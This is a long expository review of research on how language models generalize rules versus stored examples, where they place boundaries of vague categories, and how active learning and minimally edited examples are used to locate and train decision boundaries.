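Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used the test to compare two ways in which a transformer can receive examples. Training can store them in the weights, or a user can put them in the prompt, the text that the network reads before answering. In small transformers trained on artificial data, the results were almost opposite:

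- When the examples were in the weights, the networks always followed the rule.
- When the examples were in the prompt, the networks split their answers about equally between the two labels, as an exemplar learner would. They had already practised learning from prompts, but on tasks that either method could solve.
- After pretraining on prompts that only the rule could solve, the networks followed the rule in new prompts too.

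Chan and colleagues then tested language models on prompts with shape words, colour words and made-up labels. A model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) was partly rule-based. It relied on the predictive feature more often than in a control condition where both features predicted the label equally well. A 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based, and a 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost entirely like an exemplar learner. The researchers suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns and that larger models are better at learning them. Size alone was not enough, since making the small transformers bigger did not make them more rule-based.

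Passing this test is much easier than learning parity. If we write green and purple as +1 and −1, and circle and diamond as +1 and −1, the maximum-margin boundary for the three examples depends only on colour. A linear classifier trained for long enough would therefore pass the test without explicitly representing a rule.

Studies from 2026 still find rule-like behaviour in language models, with exceptions. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked a small language model, GPT-2, during training. When it learned a grammatical construction, behaviour common to a whole class of words appeared before behaviour specific to individual words. We would expect the reverse order from a learner that began by storing individual examples. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that language models can follow the rules of invented languages, including one based on word-order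 parity, and argues that memorised text can't explain this.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people extended a new pattern, based on the relation between active and passive sentences, in an almost all-or-nothing way, whereas language models were consistently less accurate on passive sentences than on active ones. The models did better when they could extend a pattern by analogy with the meanings of sentences.

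### Addition with part of the table missing

Addition allows a stricter test because the researcher knows the right answer to every sum. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, trained GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they chose the test sums at random, it got every one right. They then removed every sum in which both numbers were between 40 and 60, a square in the middle of the addition table, and trained the model on the rest. Although the training set still contained more than 95% of all sums, the model failed on many in the middle of the square and succeeded mainly near the edges, where similar sums remained in the training set.

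A smaller square, 10 numbers wide, caused no errors. The model failed only when the test sums were far enough from the training examples, as we would expect if it depended on nearby cases. Similar gaps appeared with larger models, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and with tables of numbers up to 500.

Training the model to write out the digit-by-digit steps changed which sums it got wrong. It could now work out 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The first needs 4 + 4 in the tens column, a step the model had often seen in the units column of other sums. The second needs 4 + 4 plus a carried 1, a step that occurs only when both numbers are in the forties, and the researchers had removed all of those sums from the training data. The model had learned to combine familiar steps, but not the general rule for producing a new one.

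Hu and colleagues next put a short program for addition in the input and trained models to quote each instruction before carrying it out. The training examples used numbers of one to five digits. Llama-2-7B then got 91% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when it had learned only to write out the steps. GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right after only 100 training examples. The remaining errors were mostly slips in basic operations, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one, rather than choices of the wrong instruction.

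The same method can help with new tasks. In a follow-up study, *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) first trained models to follow written rules on 76 tasks, with inputs of length 1 to 15. They then trained the models on 12 other tasks, with inputs of length only 1 to 5. A 32-billion-parameter model lost little accuracy up to length 30, while a 7-billion-parameter model lost more. Much of the improvement came from repeating a step the right number of times, which models without the earlier training often failed to do.

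### What newer models do with a rule

Researchers still disagree about how language models add without being given a procedure. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the two main views, that models work through the digits with something like an algorithm or that they combine many narrow shortcuts. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) supports a version of the second view. Models write a sum from left to right, although carries move from right to left, and they seem to look only one digit ahead. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether the answer begins with 3 or 4 depends on the units, which are two places away from the first digit. Looking one digit ahead works for many pairs of numbers but fails more often when there are more numbers to add.

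In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models an explicit rule for adding one digit at a time and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. Barman and colleagues interpret such declines as evidence that the models have not fully learned to apply a rule repeatedly, since the rule is the same for longer numbers.

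A model could also follow the right rule but make occasional errors. If Qwen3-32B made independent errors at the rate its five-digit score implies, it would get about 48% (0.9⁷) of the 35-digit sums right, not far above its actual 39%. The same calculation predicts 25% for Llama, so its fall to zero needs another explanation. The written steps give stronger evidence against rule-following, both when the answers are right and when they are wrong. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a fully correct record of the steps.

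A model can also find the right rule for a word problem and then fail to apply it. Barman and colleagues asked models to write a formula for a problem, such as (a − b − c) × d, and then use it on a new problem with the same structure. Qwen3-32B produced the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of the 191 matching problems when the numbers were ordinary, but only 90 when they covered a much wider range. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

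AI systems now write long proofs in which a computer checks every step against exact definitions. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Such systems can clearly work with sharp concepts when a checker enforces them, but the proofs don't show how the network sorts cases without one.

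## Where language models draw the line in vague everyday categories

There is no established correct answer to whether a bookend is furniture, but researchers can still check whether a model's answers are uncertain for the same items as people's.

Suppose x is how closely an item resembles typical furniture, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the share of people who call it furniture follows a logistic curve with its boundary at c and steepness k:

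p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − c)))

The table uses invented numbers to compare people with three models, each with a different fault.

| Share or probability of "yes" | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 5 | x = 6 | x = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (c = 5, k = 1) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Boundary nearly missing (c = 5, k = 0.05) | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Boundary misplaced (c = 6, k = 1) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
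| Boundary too steep (c = 5, k = 5) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The steep model nearly always gives the answer that most people give, so a test that checks only for the majority answer would not reveal its fault.

### Changing one quantity in small steps

The sorites paradox suggests a simple experiment in which one quantity is changed a little at a time to see when the model's answer changes. Misra and Rayz (2021), in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, ran an early version on RoBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence gave a temperature, such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room". The second called the room freezing, cold, cool, warm or hot. They raised the temperature one degree at a time, from −50 to 50 in Celsius and from −50 to 122 in Fahrenheit or when no unit was given. They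 also varied the location, which gave 13,410 pairs of sentences in total.

The model gave a probability that the second sentence followed from the first. For 70 degrees in the living room, the probability was 0.93 for "cool", 0.90 for "warm" and 0.71 for "hot". These don't have to add up to 1, because the model scored each word separately. Across the whole range of temperatures, the probabilities were noisy but mostly rose and fell in a sensible order.

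Misra and Rayz also compared the scores with a proposal by Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy sets. In his proposal, "very" squares the degree of membership, so a room that is warm to degree 0.8 is very warm to degree 0.64. Raising the "warm" scores to a power close to 2 gave the best match to the "hot" scores, so the model treated "hot" much like "very warm". The match is loose in individual cases. For the living room, squaring the "warm" score of 0.90 gives 0.81, well above the "hot" score of 0.71.

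The model had graded categories, but some of its boundaries were badly placed. At 50 °C, which is dangerously hot, it scored "cold" higher than "hot". We can't tell whether its scores changed with temperature at the right rate, because Misra and Rayz collected no human judgments. A score of 0.9 for "warm" could also reflect high confidence that the room was definitely warm, rather than a degree of warmth.

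The way models represent numbers may also distort the results of tests that step through them. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that language models' internal representations of numbers are warped where the number of digits changes. If a model starts calling a pile of sand a heap at 100 grains, the reason may be that 100 has one more digit than 99.

Some studies ask models to turn vague words into numbers. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, converts ten words of intensity into numerical settings. The model kept the rough order of the words but lost finer distinctions between them. The study did not compare the model with people, who may blur the same words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with human norms for words of probability.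 The models differed most from those norms on "possible", which people can use for anything from a remote chance to an even chance.

*VAQUUM* (2025) used pictures instead of numerals. It compared how people and models that process both images and text judge statements containing vague quantifiers, such as "few" and "many". The models followed the human pattern to some extent, but how closely depended on how the researchers questioned them.

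### Emotions are further apart in models than in people

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compared eight language models with 72 people in the United States, using 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. In each scenario, the reader imagined a recent event and was told which emotion it had caused, such as guilt. People and models then rated the event from 1 to 11 on 17 qualities, including how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. These ratings make each scenario a point with 17 coordinates, so the scenarios for each emotion form a cloud of points.

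In every model, the clouds were tighter and further apart than in people. This difference was largest in newer commercial models such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so greater general ability had not made the models more like people.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to use a person's or model's 17 ratings to identify which of 15 emotions the scenario had named. They scored it by F1, which for guilt, for example, combines the share of "guilt" guesses that were right with the share of guilt scenarios it found, and averaged the scores over all emotions. Random guessing would score about 0.07. The classifier scored 0.26 on people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models'. When it only had to distinguish between two emotions, where chance is 0.5, its accuracy was 0.76 for people and 0.94 to 0.97 for models.

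These figures measure how predictable each emotion's ratings are, not how well anyone recognises emotions or how often models agree with people. If a model rates every guilty episode as about equally unpleasant and effortful, the classifier will easily recognise guilt, but it will have more trouble with the ratings of people who find one guilty episode trivial and another unbearable.

Part of the difference could come from pooling ratings across people. About four people rated each scenario, and different people rated different scenarios, so personal differences make the human ratings more spread out. The researchers report that their results hold after they control for sampling noise in the human data. A more serious limitation is that they chose scenarios that clearly evoked a single emotion. The study therefore compares how varied the clear cases are and can't show what models do with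 an episode that is partly guilt and partly shame.

The researchers also tested whether naming the emotion had caused the effect by leaving the name out. The models' emotions moved somewhat closer together but were still more separate than people's. Without the name, the models also interpreted 47% of the scenarios as a different emotion from the intended one. There is no comparable human figure, because people always saw the name. Asking models to answer as people of various nationalities changed little. Giving them personalities made their ratings more varied, but the personalities that increased variation most also made the ratings less like people's on average.

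The researchers compared different stages of training in one family of models, OLMo 3. Ratings within each emotion were already too uniform after the initial training on text. The distance between emotions grew most in a later stage that used material rich in reasoning. The final stages, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, hardly changed either measure, but they concentrated more of the model's probability on particular answers.

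### Looking for boundaries in embeddings

A language model represents a word or passage as a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can look for categories by measuring the distances between embeddings, without asking the model a question.

Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, embedded posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 of them about mental health. They averaged the embeddings for each community to get its prototype, then compared the distances between prototypes with a table, based on expert knowledge, of each community's associated symptoms. For the 17 mental-health communities, the correlation was 0.63 in the larger of two Qwen3 models and rose to 0.76 after further training to recognise which community each post came from.

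They treat a post's distance from its own prototype as a sign that it is near a boundary. This runs together atypical members and borderline cases. They also define a better measure, the prototype margin:

m = distance to the nearest other prototype − distance to the post's own prototype

Suppose one post is 0.5 from its own prototype and 0.9 from the nearest other prototype, so its margin is m = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A second post is 0.3 from its own prototype and 0.35 from the nearest other, so its margin is m = 0.05. The first post is less typical, but the second is much closer to the boundary. A post with a negative margin is on the wrong side of the boundary.

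Zhu, Duan and Li also derive how often this should happen in an idealised case. If posts scatter equally in all directions around two prototypes, the share on the wrong side is:

Φ(−Δ / 2σ)

Here Δ is the distance between the prototypes, σ is the scatter in any one direction, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. About 16% of posts are on the wrong side when Δ is twice σ, and about 2% when it is four times σ.

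After the extra training, the remaining confusion was mostly between communities with related symptoms, where an expert might expect it. But no one had judged which posts were borderline. The label records only where someone posted, and a person with both anxiety and depression could reasonably have chosen either community.

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared pairs of concepts that they expected to be increasingly hard to separate. They took 100 sentences for each concept. To measure separation, they divided the average distance between sentences from different concepts by the average distance between sentences from the same concept, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

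| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| Hate speech and other speech | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The last pair stands out in both models, and adding an instruction to classify the text did not restore the separation. Ponde and colleagues connect this to people's disagreement about hate speech. But computer science and Shakespeare also differ in topic and vocabulary, whereas the hate speech and other speech all came from tweets about the 2020 American election. Sentences with odd and even word counts would probably also have a ratio near 1, although the boundary between them is sharp.

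A ratio near 1 doesn't show that the boundary is missing either, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose embeddings within each class vary independently in 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the means of two classes differ by 4 in only one direction. The average squared distance is 200 within a class and 216 between classes, so the ratio of distances is about √(216/200), or 1.04. A classifier that used the one informative direction would still be right about 98% of the time.

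In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised 1,049 items in 34 categories from the classic human studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They extracted embeddings of the items from more than 40 models and used the k-means algorithm to sort them into as many clusters as there were human categories. The clusters' agreement with the human categories, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

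Shani and colleagues' result is evidence that language models capture roughly which items belong to human categories. They conclude that models capture the categories' boundaries, but the result is weaker evidence for that because they did not score the doubtful items separately. Clear cases such as chairs and robins can produce substantial agreement even if the clusters put doubtful items such as bookends in the wrong place.

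They also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the expense of nuance. But their measure of efficiency penalises the squared distance between each item and the centre of its cluster, which is what k-means tries to minimise. The measure therefore favours clusters that k-means has fitted to the embeddings over categories that people formed without seeing them.

### Typicality

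Typicality ratings test whether a model orders the members of a category as people do. The early results were weak. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) cites an average correlation with human ratings of only 0.29 over 16 categories for word2vec, which embeds single words. In a later comparison of 19 models, the best reached about 0.40. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) also tested whether models, like people, are more likely to extend a new fact to a whole category when they learn it about a typical member. The models again resembled people only modestly.

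Shani and colleagues found little improvement in newer models' embeddings. They measured the similarity between each item's embedding and that of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation between this similarity and human ratings was below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text, compared with 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated categories best were worse at ordering the members within them. We might expect this from neural collapse, though these models were not trained with the categories as labels.

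The similarity of two embeddings may be a poor guide to what a model would answer. *Uncovering Semantics Concepts Using GPT-4* instead asked GPT-4 directly to rate how typical books were of their genres and politicians' tweets were of their parties. GPT-4's ratings matched people's at least as well as those of the best earlier method, which had needed training on the same kind of data.

Models do best on pairs of category members when one comes to people's minds much more readily than the other. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested models on pairs from everyday Italian categories. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, was almost 20% more accurate when this gap was large than when it was small.

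### Whether a forced answer creates false sharpness

People who can only answer "yes" or "no" will give a definite answer even when they are in doubt. McCloskey and Glucksberg also forced their students to choose, but they could still detect doubt because the students disagreed with each other and reversed their own answers. A single answer from a single model can't show disagreements or reversals like these.

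The answer format can make a model look more decisive than people. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) tested whether a word still applied in scenarios where something relevant to its meaning had gone wrong. GPT-4's yes-or-no answers had a correlation of 0.88 with people's judgments but were closer to all-or-nothing. The people, however, had used a rating scale, and when GPT-4 used the same scale, its answers were closer to theirs.

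Some differences between models and people remain even when answers are given on a rating scale. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) used questions such as whether a fake concert is still a concert, which people answer differently depending on the story around it. Models could handle unfamiliar word combinations but did not reproduce the full spread of human ratings.

Adding a third option is not enough either. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tested seven small open models on plural statements in mixed cases. If half the books on a shelf are red, for instance, it seems wrong to say either that the books are red or that they are not. The models could answer "true", "false" or "neither" to each of the two opposite statements. On average, they answered "neither" to both in only about 5% of mixed cases. They called both false in 38%, and answered "neither" to one and "false"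 to the other in 36%. With a different prompt, one model answered "neither" to both in 56% of mixed cases, but the others stayed below 10%. Plural statements differ from vague adjectives, but the result suggests that a model may use a middle option inconsistently.

The reply format sometimes makes little difference to which member of a category a model names. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of each of 96 categories. When asked for a tree, 94% named an oak if they could reply with only one word and 95% did if they could reply freely, so the one-word limit did not cause their preference for the most typical member. The limit did affect answers in categories of names, where the most common answer for a painter changed from Picasso to Van Gogh when the limit was removed.

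### Answers, probabilities and repeated samples

A more informative method is to read the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no" before it answers. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, the model is close to undecided, even though its most likely answer is "yes". But these probabilities depend on the wording of the question, and the OLMo results suggest that assistant training makes them more extreme without a matching change in the underlying concepts.

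The best method may also depend on the model. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested judgments about which sentence suits a context. Direct questions worked poorly with small models. With larger models in the Gemma 4 family, asking them to choose between two sentences was much more accurate than comparing the sentences' probabilities. That task had right answers, and the most accurate method for such a task may not be the best way to measure a model's uncertainty.

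Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. For one-word answers, this only estimates probabilities that they could have read directly, and sampling can distort those probabilities. Developers usually let users set a "temperature", which divides the scores before softmax. A temperature of 0.7 multiplies the scores by about 1.4, which turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.77 and makes the boundary steeper, although the model has not changed.

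Models can also be poor at producing random answers. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat simulated coin flips and dice rolls, five times with each of two prompts. Every flip came up heads and every roll was a 4. The models presumably encode the fact that a coin has two equally likely sides, so identical samples don't prove that a model represents only one possibility.

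The remaining option is to ask the model what share of people would say yes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with repeated sampling on judgments of hate speech, emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. If three of five people call a post hateful, the share who say yes, p, is 0.6, and the variance, p(1 − p), is 0.24. A model that answers "hateful" in all ten samples has an estimated p of 1 and a variance of 0, so it predicts the majority correctly but misses the disagreement.

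On the items that divided people most, the proportions that models stated were closer to the human split than the proportions from sampling in 98.3% of the comparisons. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. It was at a disadvantage in matching the split, though, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that correctly estimated that 60% of people would choose "hateful" should give that answer every time. The result is a good reason to ask for proportions, but weaker evidence that the models had failed to detect the disagreement.

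Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with versions trained with rewards for reasoning their way to answers that a program can check. On the most disputed items, the reasoning versions did better in only 18% of comparisons. Reasoning itself is probably not the cause, because an ordinary chat model did better when it wrote out its reasoning. Training on tasks with one right answer may instead teach a model to look for a single right answer even when there isn't one.

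Some of these human disagreements arise mainly because people have different meanings in mind, not because a boundary is vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes vagueness, where one meaning has unclear limits, from ambiguity, where a word has several meanings. Two people may disagree about whether a post is harmful because one is thinking of emotional harm and the other of physical harm. A model could correctly report that people split 50–50 without having learned the limits of either meaning.

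### Missing, misplaced or too steep

Little evidence suggests that the boundaries are missing. Models group everyday items well above chance, and even RoBERTa put temperature words in roughly the right order. The hate-speech result comes closest to showing a missing boundary, but its method can overlook a boundary that a classifier would find easily.

Models misplace some boundaries, as with RoBERTa's "cold" at 50 °C and perhaps newer models' use of "possible". It is hard to say how common this is, because most of the studies compare overall groupings, rankings or spreads. To locate a boundary, researchers would need to estimate both c and k for people and models on the same series of items.

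The strongest evidence is for boundaries that are too steep, especially in models' answers. GPT-4's forced answers were more extreme than people's ratings, and the reasoning models did worst where people disagreed most. The question format explains some of this but perhaps not all, since even models that could answer "neither" seldom gave that answer to both of two opposite statements. The emotion study suggests that some of the excess steepness may arise before the model answers, although clear cases can be uniform without the boundary being steep.

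Whether a steep boundary is a fault also depends on what the model is asked. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted one another, so one person's curve is usually steeper than the whole group's. A model that firmly classifies a bookend as furniture may be behaving like one fairly decided person. If it also estimates that 95% of people would agree, that estimate is wrong, and researchers can check it against people's answers.

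## Testing and labelling boundary examples

If a network has put a boundary in the wrong place, the obvious remedy is to train it on labelled examples from near the boundary. Engineers usually repeat a cycle in which a program finds items the current model classifies with low confidence, people label them, and the model trains on the new labels. Computer scientists call this active learning because the learner selects the items to be labelled, whereas in passive learning they are picked at random.

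### How many labels a good question saves

A single threshold gives the simplest example of how active learning can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose items lie evenly between 0 and 1, with those below 0.55 in class B and the rest in class A. An active learner first requests the label at 0.5. The label is B, so the threshold must be higher. The learner then requests labels at 0.75 (A), 0.625 (A), 0.5625 (A) and 0.53125 (B), which place the threshold between 0.53125 and 0.5625. Each label halves the range, so ten labels reduce its width to 1/1,024.

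A learner given random examples knows only that the threshold lies between the highest B and the lowest A it has seen. With n examples, neighbouring ones are about 1/n apart, so placing the threshold within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels. Choosing which examples to label saves more labels as the required precision increases. The computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta notes in *Two faces of active learning* that an active learner, which makes this choice, needs only about 20 labels when a passive one needs a million.

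This calculation assumes that every answer is correct. Occasional errors slow the search but need not prevent it from finding the boundary, as long as judges are clearly more likely to be right than wrong about every item. Castro and Nowak's *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* describes a method that tracks how plausible each possible position of the boundary is. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time and answers "A" at 0.5. Every position below 0.5 is now nine times as plausible as every position above it. The next question is about the point with half the total plausibility on each side, about 0.28. With a version of this method, the error still shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows.

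The boundary of a vague category is harder to find because people's answers become less informative as the search gets closer to it. Suppose 50% of people say yes to an item at the boundary and the share rises linearly, so that 50.1% say yes to an item 0.001 above it. Distinguishing 50.1% from 50% takes about a million judgments.

Castro and Nowak measured how far a learner's error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier. They proved that, with this kind of noise, the excess after n labels can shrink no faster than 1/n for an active learner and n^(−2/3) for a passive one. Ignoring constant factors, reducing it to 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels if the learner chooses the examples, or 32,000 if they are random. That saving is useful, but proportionally much smaller than going from 1,000 to 10. If the share of yes answers changes even more gradually near the boundary, the two rates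 become almost the same.

An active learner can also waste questions on items that have no clear answer. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) shows that when inputs are spread fairly evenly, the learner gains mainly from regions where one label is clearly better. It should give up on regions where two labels are nearly tied, but it can't recognise them efficiently. A program that always asks about the most doubtful item might therefore use all its questions on cases such as whether bookends are furniture.

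### Why the saving can vanish

When items vary in more than one dimension, choosing which ones to ask about may help very little, even if every answer is correct. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) gives an example in which items lie evenly around a circle and a straight line separates the two classes. Suppose the line cuts off only a thousandth of the circle. That slice could be in any of 1,000 separate places, and each question rules out only one of them. The learner has to ask about roughly 500 items to have an even chance of finding the slice, so it does little better than if it had picked items at random.

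Once the learner has found one item in the slice, binary search quickly locates both edges. Finding the first member of a rare class takes many more labels, and this is also true on a line if the category is a narrow interval. If the two classes are about the same size, a few random labels will find members of both. Dasgupta also notes that the exponential saving is still possible in any number of dimensions if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the boundary must pass through its centre, so high dimension alone is not always the obstacle.

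For curved boundaries, however, the number of dimensions matters a great deal. Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* gives the best possible rates at which error can fall as labels are added, for boundaries of a given smoothness. If the boundary is twice differentiable and the labels are reliable everywhere, then, ignoring constant factors, a million labels in three dimensions reduce the error to about 0.001 for a passive learner and 0.000001 for an active one. In 11 dimensions, the errors are about 0.10 and 0.06.

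Asking only about the most doubtful items can also leave a learner confidently wrong. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example in which items fall into four groups along a line, with 90% of them in the two outer groups. The first random labels probably all come from the outer groups, so the learner puts its threshold in one of the small groups between them and asks all its later questions there. It never asks about the other small group, which it has mislabelled, and it ends with an error rate of 5% when a different threshold would give 2.5%.

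A safer rule is to request a label for an item whenever any two classifiers that fit all the labels so far would classify it differently. For the classes {0, 1, 2, 5} and {6, 12, 12, 14}, every threshold that fits lies between 5 and 6, so a new item at 5.4 needs a label but one at 3 or 9 does not.

### Questions that people could not answer

Binary search requires an item at a specific point, and a collection of real items may not contain one, but the learner can make its own. Baum and Lang first tried this with a target network supplying the labels. On the larger problems, ordinary training got stuck after 150 hours of computing, with only about 90% of its training examples right. Their query method could learn complicated functions, including parity on 200 bits, to 99.7% accuracy. Choosing the queries helps with parity because a learner that can flip one bit at a time sees immediately whether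 that bit matters, whereas labels on random examples give it almost no guidance.

In 1992 Baum and Lang replaced the target network with people, and the method failed. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes the experiment. The program took two images of handwritten digits, such as a 5 and a 7, and generated the images on the line between them. Labelling these one at a time seemed likely to produce mistakes, so people scanned through them with a mouse and clicked on one that seemed at the edge of recognisability. Many of the images near the middle were blurs that looked like neither digit.

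The method that used people's answers did worse than three standard methods that learned from additional real examples. It also did worse than a rule that put the boundary halfway between the two original images, which amounts to a prototype learner with one example per class. It did better than only one alternative, a boundary through the midpoint in a random direction. Baum and Lang suggested that people could not reliably answer the question.

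Many researchers concluded that learners should not invent their own questions. Bary argues that this conclusion went too far, because scanning for a boundary between digits is an unnatural task and the method did not use further real examples. A more basic problem with such questions is that knowing how to tell a 5 from a 7 gives people no reason to call a meaningless blur one or the other.

Later researchers tried to keep the questions meaningful. Most often, they choose questions from a large collection of real, unlabelled items, though few of these may be near the boundary. In some theories, the judge can answer "I don't know". In others, the learner can ask only about small changes to real examples. Bary proved that changing one feature at a time can make certain logical rules learnable when examples alone would not be enough, assuming that another standard learning problem is hard.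 *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) applied the idea to text by searching for edited versions that a classifier was uncertain about, although a simulated expert provided the labels.

In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) returned to Baum and Lang's question with better images, using a generator whose feature space contains a recognisable picture at most points. Their program drew a line through that space at right angles to the classifier's current boundary, generated a row of pictures along it, and asked an annotator to mark where the pictures changed class. For example, a 0 might gradually turn into an 8. They then trained the classifier on both ordinary labels and the marked points, aiming to make its boundary pass exactly through those points.

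In Huijser and van Gemert's main comparison, the program made 150 queries, choosing the items the classifier was least certain about. Marking boundaries raised average accuracy over the whole run from 96.0% to 97.2% on clean handwritten digits and from 79.1% to 82.9% on photographed house numbers. A classifier trained on all the labels took the place of human judges here, but the researchers also tested human judges, who could mark the change effectively.

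Language models now make it easy to generate readable text near a boundary. *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) describes a system called CoAlign that trains a small model on one concept and a larger one on everything. A user might teach the larger model that mentioning a religion, as in "I'm Muslim", is neutral. After many such examples, the larger model may wrongly label "I love Islam" neutral too. CoAlign uses a language model to write sentences on which the two models disagree, and the user either labels each sentence or rejects it as irrelevant to the concept. At least one model must be wrong about each relevant sentence, so every label corrects an error. When the system had to choose from existing text instead, choosing sentences on which the models disagreed worked better than choosing at random or by uncertainty.

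### Small edits as a test and as training data

Boundary examples can also show where a trained model goes wrong. Matt Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to alter test examples slightly, usually in ways that changed the correct label. For instance, an editor might turn "a clever film that earns its ending" into "a clever film that wastes its ending". These are boundary examples because they differ by only one word, but they aren't borderline cases, since nobody would doubt the correct label for either. If a model mislabels one, it has clearly made an error.

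Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten language datasets. Models did worse on these than on the original tests, by as much as 25%, while people did about equally well on both where the researchers tested them. They also counted how often a model got every member of a set right, which is a stricter measure. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four members of a set right only 66% of the time.

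Training on such examples also seems natural. For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton paid people to change the sentiment of film reviews while altering as little else as possible. Classifiers trained on the original reviews often failed on the revised ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did well on both and relied less on irrelevant clues, such as a film's genre.

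Later results were mixed. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman compared edited and unedited training sets of similar size for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on the edited examples generalized no better and were sometimes less robust. The comparison matters because the people editing examples could use that time to write new ones.

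Nitish Joshi and He He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that a lack of variety in the edits limited their value and could strengthen existing spurious correlations. A model trained on edited pairs learns that the changed words matter, but it may also learn to ignore whatever stayed the same. If editors nearly always reverse a review's sentiment by changing its adjectives, the model may rely on adjectives and miss sarcasm. Edited pairs therefore locate the boundary well only for the kinds of change that the editors thought to make.

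### When hard examples are worth more than typical ones

Typical examples are more useful when a learner has very little data. Suppose the correct rule is that an item belongs to class A if its first coordinate is positive. A maximum-margin learner, whose boundary must pass through the origin, sees one example of each class. With typical examples at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), its boundary is 18° from the correct one. With boundary examples at (0.1, 3) and (−0.1, −3), it is off by 88°, hardly better than guessing, because these examples contain little information about the general direction in which the classes differ.

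Once a learner knows roughly where the boundary lies, further typical examples add almost no information. In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, Ben Sorscher, Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2022) showed for a simple classifier that it is best to keep the easy examples when data are scarce and the hard ones when data are plentiful. In theory, keeping the right examples can make error fall much faster as the dataset grows than keeping random ones does.

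Sorscher and colleagues also tested the idea on ImageNet. They clustered the images using the features of a network trained without labels, and treated an image as hard if it was far from its nearest cluster centre. They could remove about 20% of the images, starting with the easiest, without losing accuracy. But this distance measures how atypical an image is, not how close it is to a class boundary, so the experiment is weaker evidence about boundary examples than the theory is.

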